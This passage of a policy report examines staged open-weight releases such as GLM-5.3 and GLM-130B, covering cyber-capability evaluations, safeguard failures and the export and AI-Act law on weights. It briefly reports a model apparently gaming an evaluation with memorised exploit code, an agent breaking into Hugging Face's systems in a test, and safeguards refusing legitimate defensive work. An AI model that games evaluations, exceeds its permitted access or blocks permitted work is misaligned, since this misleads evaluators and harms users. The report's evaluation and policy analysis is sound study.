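The review could prevent some misuse if a large cloud company would otherwise have offered the model without adequate checks. But it doesn't apply to smaller hosting companies or to people who run the model themselves, and criminals can ignore the licence. The review also gives Z.ai influence over some of the companies best placed to compete with its own hosted service, so commercial motives may have mattered as much as safety. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the ordinary MIT licence.

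As with GLM-5.2, the hardware is a bigger obstacle than the licence. Even the smallest compressed version Cornelißen lists takes up 217 gigabytes, with a clear loss of quality. Cornelißen argues that anyone who could afford a suitable machine could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied. This comparison leaves out a privately run model's main attraction for an attacker, which is that no provider can block it. Cornelißen acknowledges this elsewhere in the article.

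### Tests after the release

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Fasano and colleagues published their own assessment for Anthropic twelve days later. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help and that its safeguards often failed in tests. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

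Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in people thinking that open weights are dangerous, but its conclusion about the safeguards fits other evidence. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular set GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks and that the model refused none of them. It completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models.

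Z.ai's training made GLM-5.3 refuse some requests. In the Hugging Face discussion *More refusals than 5.2*, a user complained that it refused more than its predecessor did. This is only one person's experience, but it fits a common problem with safeguards, which can annoy honest users without stopping determined attackers.

Safeguards offer little lasting protection once the weights are public, as CAISI (2026) noted when it assessed GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai acknowledged in its launch post that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after release. Two weeks of strengthening safeguards could improve Z.ai's own service but did much less to make the downloadable copy safe.

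Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October with ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none.

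These results agree fairly well with Z.ai's own. A score of 54.4% equals 8.7 points out of 16, and CAISI reported about 9.8. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute generally allowed only one, so the scores should differ somewhat.

The institute almost reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61, below GLM-5.2, because it submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test, the score rose more than thirteenfold. A laboratory that checks a model for two weeks before release could make the same mistake and conclude that the model is harmless.

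High scores on known flaws may also exaggerate what a model can do with new ones. The Japanese institute notes that GLM-5.3's training data may have included published analyses of the V8 vulnerabilities. Irregular found direct evidence of this problem in separate tests, where the model had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined.

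The V8 tests also left out the rest of the browser, including the protections that isolate web pages from the computer. They are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can write working exploits for one component, but they don't show that it can break into an ordinary user's machine.

### What defenders gained

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, especially those without access to restricted American models. When it announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces". It launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities, and a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model.

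Some evidence already supported this argument. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping. Cornelißen describes a similar case, in which a commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in an open-source developer's own software. Defenders who run a model themselves don't face this problem, at least if they can remove or avoid its refusals.

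Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said that his engineers had tested GLM-5.3's ability to find bugs and that its low price would make it a "boon for defensive security work". In the Japanese tests, running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost about $679, or $16.57 each. Small teams could afford to check their most important software at that price, but criminals would have access to the same price.

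Finding possible flaws is only the start of the work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a review of the security tests, cites the CyberGym paper's finding that 759 crashes yielded only nine confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. A faster scanner may leave a program's maintainers with more reports than they can check.

The Japanese institute suggests that companies also use tests of open-weight models to decide which flaws to repair first. If a model has produced a working exploit for a product a company uses, the company could check whether its version is vulnerable and whether outsiders can reach it. The institute has not tested whether this improves companies' decisions. It warns them against postponing a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, since an attacker may give the same model better tools or more attempts.

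### Removing knowledge or restricting access for longer

Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers before releasing the weights. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights 12 days later. According to The Next Web, Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

Unlike a filter on a hosted service, this kind of limit stays with the downloaded file. But the reduction was small: the previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a potential 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Much of what remained probably came from general programming skill, since attackers and programmers need many of the same abilities. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material, though this would take more effort than using a model that had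 already learned it.

Anthropic has kept the weights of its Mythos models private and restricted who can use the models. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected defenders through Project Glasswing rather than selling it to the public. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic later limited Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and offered the public Fable 5, the same model with cybersecurity safeguards.

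| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | Two-week delay | Cyberattack material removed from training | Approved organisations only |
| Weights | Public after 14 days | Public after 12 days | Private |
| Can the developer withdraw access? | Only to its hosted service | Only to its hosted service | Yes |

Anthropic's approach gives defenders the longest head start and lets the company cut off anyone who breaks its rules. But Anthropic must also decide which defenders deserve access, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be less likely to qualify than a large company. Z.ai's criticism on this point is reasonable, even though Z.ai also chose its own partners for the first two weeks.

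Restricting access to a model delays misuse only until someone else releases a comparable one. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building exploits on its own. GLM-5.3's weights became public 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues don't claim that the two models are equal, and Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

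The time available may be getting shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### What two weeks could achieve

A simple model shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Suppose defenders find all the flaws on the first day, and software makers then repair the same proportion of the remaining flaws each day. If they need h days to repair half, the share they have repaired after 14 days is:

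1 − 2^(−14/h)

| Days needed to repair half | Repaired after 14 days | Days needed to repair 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 75% | 23 |
| 14 | 50% | 47 |
| 30 | 28% | 100 |
| 90 | 10% | 299 |

These rates are only illustrative. But if software makers needed a month to repair half of the roughly 1,000 more serious flaws that Z.ai reported, more than 700 would still have been unrepaired when the weights were released. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that defenders find every flaw at once and that users install each repair immediately. On the other hand, Z.ai's partners had found many flaws before the announcement, so some repairs may have started earlier.

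The same formula shows why the months before GLM-5.3 probably mattered more. If defenders had found the relevant flaws with Mythos Preview on 7 April, and software makers needed 30 days to repair half of them, about 95% would have been repaired by 14 August. Waiting until 28 August would have raised this to about 96%. If repairing half took 90 days instead, the two extra weeks would have raised the share from 63% to 67%.

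Z.ai's delay could have helped more with software that Project Glasswing had not covered. Baptista and Chen describe Glasswing as a consortium of Western companies, so Chinese software makers may have had no comparable head start. The two weeks and the testing before the announcement could have been their first chance to use such a capable model.

The delay also gave Z.ai time to discover a reason not to release the weights. But Z.ai had announced an approximate date before finishing its assessments, and it released the model on schedule. A later or conditional date would have made it easier to act on a bad result. For example, Z.ai could have waited until software makers fixed a set share of the serious flaws its partners had reported, with a time limit so that one slow company could not block the release.

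## Does the law treat weights released on application as open?

The law mostly does not treat weights released on application as open. GLM-130B's terms would fail the European Union's test for open-source models, the American test for published software and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. China's rules depend instead on whether a developer offers a service to the public. The research-only licence causes more of these failures than the application form does. Most of the rules are newer than GLM-130B, so failing them now does not mean the team broke any law in 2022.

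### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. According to the European Commission, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training GLM-130B took about three times that many operations, so it would count, but ChatGLM-6B would fall below the threshold.

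The provider of such a model must document it for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Articles 53 and 54 exempt some open-source models from the duties to document the model, inform companies that build on it and appoint a representative. The exemptions apply only if the licence allows "the access, usage, modification, and distribution of the model" and the weights are "publicly available", along with information about the model's architecture and use.

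Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not meet these conditions. The provider must not make money from the model either, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. CADE adds that the guidelines are not legally binding, but that the EU's AI Office will base its enforcement on them.

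| Condition | GLM-130B's terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may have access | Form, apparently with quick approval | Arguable |
| Free use | Non-commercial research only | Fails |
| Free modification | Not for commercial or military purposes | Fails |
| Free distribution | No right to transfer or sublicense | Fails |
| No monetisation | Free of charge | Probably passes |
| Public information on architecture and use | Paper and code online | Passes |
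| Public weights | Sent on application | Probably fails |

The application form alone might not have disqualified GLM-130B from the exemption. The guidelines allow reasonable security measures, such as verifying users, if they don't discriminate unjustifiably. A form that approved nearly everyone could count as such a measure. Meta's form for OPT-175B would be less likely to qualify, because Meta gave priority to people with publications and university email addresses, and those criteria have little to do with verifying who applicants are.

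An application form can also cause a problem under the ban on monetisation. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, treats the use of personal data as a kind of payment unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Listing the organisations that applied, as the GLM-130B team did in presentations, doesn't obviously break this rule, since an organisation's name is not personal data. Using applicants' email addresses to advertise a paid product might break it.

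The research-only licence could help the developers in a different way, because the Act does not cover models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* points out that many academic developers have no duties under the Act, and neither do people who develop models outside any commercial activity. A university that released a model like GLM-130B without a company's help would have a good case for this exemption. But Zhipu sponsored GLM-130B and later sold a chatbot based on it, which makes "sole purpose" hard to defend.

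Failing the test would have meant fairly little extra work for the team. Much of the documentation that regulators want was already in the paper, and even open-source developers must write a copyright policy and a data summary. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The most capable models, those with "systemic risk", do not get the exemption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers must notify the Commission and take steps to keep the models safe and secure, even if they are open source. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, about 32 times the compute used to train GLM-130B.

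### What "published" means in American export law

The US Export Administration Regulations list the goods, software and technical information that may need a government licence to leave the country. Unclassified software is generally outside the regulations if it is "published". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as having been made available "to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example in a public library or on a website that anyone can visit.

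GLM-130B's weights fail the second part of this definition because the licence limits distribution. It is less clear whether the form also makes the weights unavailable "to the public". The regulation accepts subscriptions open without restriction to any individual who wants one. A form with automatic approval is similar to such a subscription, but a form with manual screening is not.

A strict reading of the definition might exclude some downloadable models too. Anyone may redistribute BLOOM, for example, but only under the same limits on use. Even the MIT licence requires copies to keep the copyright notice. A sensible reading would ignore conditions that don't limit who can receive the software, but the regulation does not make that distinction.

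Posting a file online does not always end the government's control over it. The regulation has exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The government could add a similar exception for model weights, but it would be hard to enforce because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

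### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025 the US government used this definition to separate controlled models from uncontrolled ones. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced an export licence for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defined a closed-weight model as "a model with weights that are not published" and had no intermediate category, so a model available on application would have counted as closed.

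GLM-130B's training compute was about a 320th of the threshold, far too little for the rule to matter. But suppose an American developer had trained a model above the threshold and wanted to share it as the GLM-130B team had. It could have sent the weights to organisations based in the United States and 18 listed countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, if they took specified security measures. For most others, it would have had to apply for a licence, which the bureau would refuse by default. Organisations in 69 countries had requested GLM-130B, and at least 50 of those countries were not on the list.

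The same developer could have put the weights on a public website without a licence. The stricter treatment of selective release looks perverse, since a public website also reaches the excluded countries. The bureau reasoned that open weights had benefits that closed ones lacked, such as letting small research groups study safety and small companies build translation tools. It also knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

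In this reasoning, the bureau overlooked access by application. It listed three kinds of people who could use closed weights: the developer, those who negotiated with the developer or another company running the model, and thieves. The hundreds of research groups that received OPT-175B technically belong to the second category, yet many were doing the kind of work the bureau wanted to protect.

Under a second exception, closed models needed no licence if they were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have reason to steal them. A developer that released weights on application would therefore have needed a licence only for a model that roughly matched or exceeded the best open-weight one, where screening applicants might deny someone a new capability.

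The rule on weights never operated in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a repeal, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) shows that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. The department formally removed the category for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The general definition of "published" was not part of that category and does not depend on it.

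### Other American policy on open weights

A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, supported the exemption for open weights. NTIA recommended against restricting them for the time being, but wanted the government to collect evidence about their risks and prepare to act if the risks grew.

NTIA considered models with "widely available" weights, a phrase from a presidential order. When it asked for public comments, it raised the possibility of defining the phrase by the number of recipients, giving 10,000 or a million organisations as examples. GLM-130B drew about a thousand requests, so it would have fallen below even the lower figure. A numerical test would reflect the fact that the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, but it would not distinguish a thousand carefully chosen laboratories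 from the first thousand people to fill in a form.

In August 2026 the US government again distinguished open models from closed ones. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American companies' open-weight models were exempt from a new voluntary federal safety review of frontier models. The White House had no plans to publish the review's framework, so developers can't tell from a public text whether a model released on application would be exempt.

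The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It had considered limits on them, but the measures Zhou describes are narrower than a general ban, such as bans on government purchases.

The Commerce Department can require a licence by writing to a particular company, even without a special category for weights. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

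The Harvard essay casts doubt on whether the order was lawful, because users of a hosted model send it text and never receive the weights. Giving someone the weights, however, is probably a "release" of technology under the export regulations, according to the essay. An American developer that sends weights to approved foreigners therefore has a weaker legal position than one that offers them an API. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might rely on the exception for published software, but this seems unlikely to work because Anthropic had kept the weights private.

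### China's distinction between research and public services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. This test does not depend on whether the developer has released the weights.

People who do offer a public service must use lawful training data, label certain output and deal with illegal content. They must also keep the service from producing material that threatens national security or unity, concerns that also appear in GLM-130B's licence. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must have its security assessed and register its algorithm with the authorities.

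Sending weights to approved researchers would probably fall outside these rules, because the definition of a provider includes anyone who offers a service through an API but does not mention downloads. If the GLM-130B team had offered its public demonstration and free API to mainland users after August 2023, however, it would probably have had to meet the rules for public services, no matter how carefully it had screened applicants for the weights. A recipient who used the weights to run a public chatbot would also have become a provider.

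Publishing weights for anyone to download is harder to classify, because the developer gives the public a model but does not run it for them. This is arguably a service too, though the text better fits a company that operates the model than one that uploads a file.

By August 2026, China had not settled on a policy for releasing weights abroad. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage "open source and openness" and also asked for security and control. The 2023 rules similarly place "equal emphasis on development and security".

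Webster notes that the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that it found the risks of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because it already monitors the platforms they would need to reach many people. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason. If officials did restrict releases for that reason, access by application could appeal to them as a compromise, though Webster does not propose it.

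### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative's definition has no legal force, but it is the strictest of the standards considered here. GLM-130B fails it because of both the application form and the licence. The team can revoke the licence at will, so even a researcher who obeys every term can lose the freedom to use the model.

The definition doesn't require developers to use a particular legal method to make weights "freely available to all". This allows for the possibility that copyright doesn't protect weights, in which case nobody would need a copyright licence to copy them. Even then, GLM-130B wouldn't have been open source, because applicants also had to agree to the terms to get the file.

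The next table separates the effects of the form and the licence by changing one at a time.

| Terms | EU exemption | "Published" in US export law | Open Source Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B's form and licence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Form with automatic approval, MIT licence | Probably passes | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Form with manual screening, MIT licence | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
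| No form, GLM-130B's licence | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Dropping the application form would not have improved GLM-130B's result in any column, but a permissive licence could have changed two of the results. Such a licence would also have made the form almost pointless, because any approved applicant could lawfully have published the weights.

### Lighter or heavier duties for access by application?

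Both the AI Act and the abandoned American rule are stricter with developers who screen applicants than with those who let anyone download a comparable model. Supporters of screening could reasonably object that this gives developers a reason to publish the weights or offer only an API instead.

The case for stricter treatment is that outsiders can examine a public model without the developer's permission. The AI Act excuses open-source developers from some of the paperwork for this reason, which applies only partly when the developer chooses who can examine the model. The GLM-130B team, for instance, had to rely on Meta's own figures for OPT-175B. Under GLM-130B's licence, the developers could withdraw permission from a researcher who published unwelcome results. There is no sign that they ever did, and Stanford's researchers tested both models, but public scrutiny shouldn't depend on a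 developer's goodwill.

Critics of the open-source exemptions would not accept public scrutiny as a substitute for regulation. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes bans on open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Others worry about the effects of compulsory screening. A writer in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

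Much of this disagreement goes away if regulators separate duties to document and test a model from duties to prevent its misuse. Documentation and testing make up for a lack of public scrutiny, so a developer that restricts access should do at least as much of both as the AI Act requires for closed models. This would be a small burden for a team that had already published a detailed paper. Duties to prevent misuse concern who gets the weights, so careful screening could justify lighter treatment than full release, at least while there are few recipients and none has leaked a copy.

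A developer should have to show that its screening is real before it gets this credit. It could publish its criteria, keep records of its decisions, require recipients to secure their copies and report any leak. The American rule already required approved recipients in allied countries to take security measures. GLM-130B's form, through which at least one applicant got the weights within minutes, would have earned no credit on this basis, while Meta's would have earned some.

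Screening also isn't worth rewarding when a model adds nothing to what people can already download. The American exception for closed models weaker than the best open one was sensible for this reason. By the same principle, OPT-175B's screening might have deserved credit in May 2022, but much less by July, when anyone could download BLOOM.
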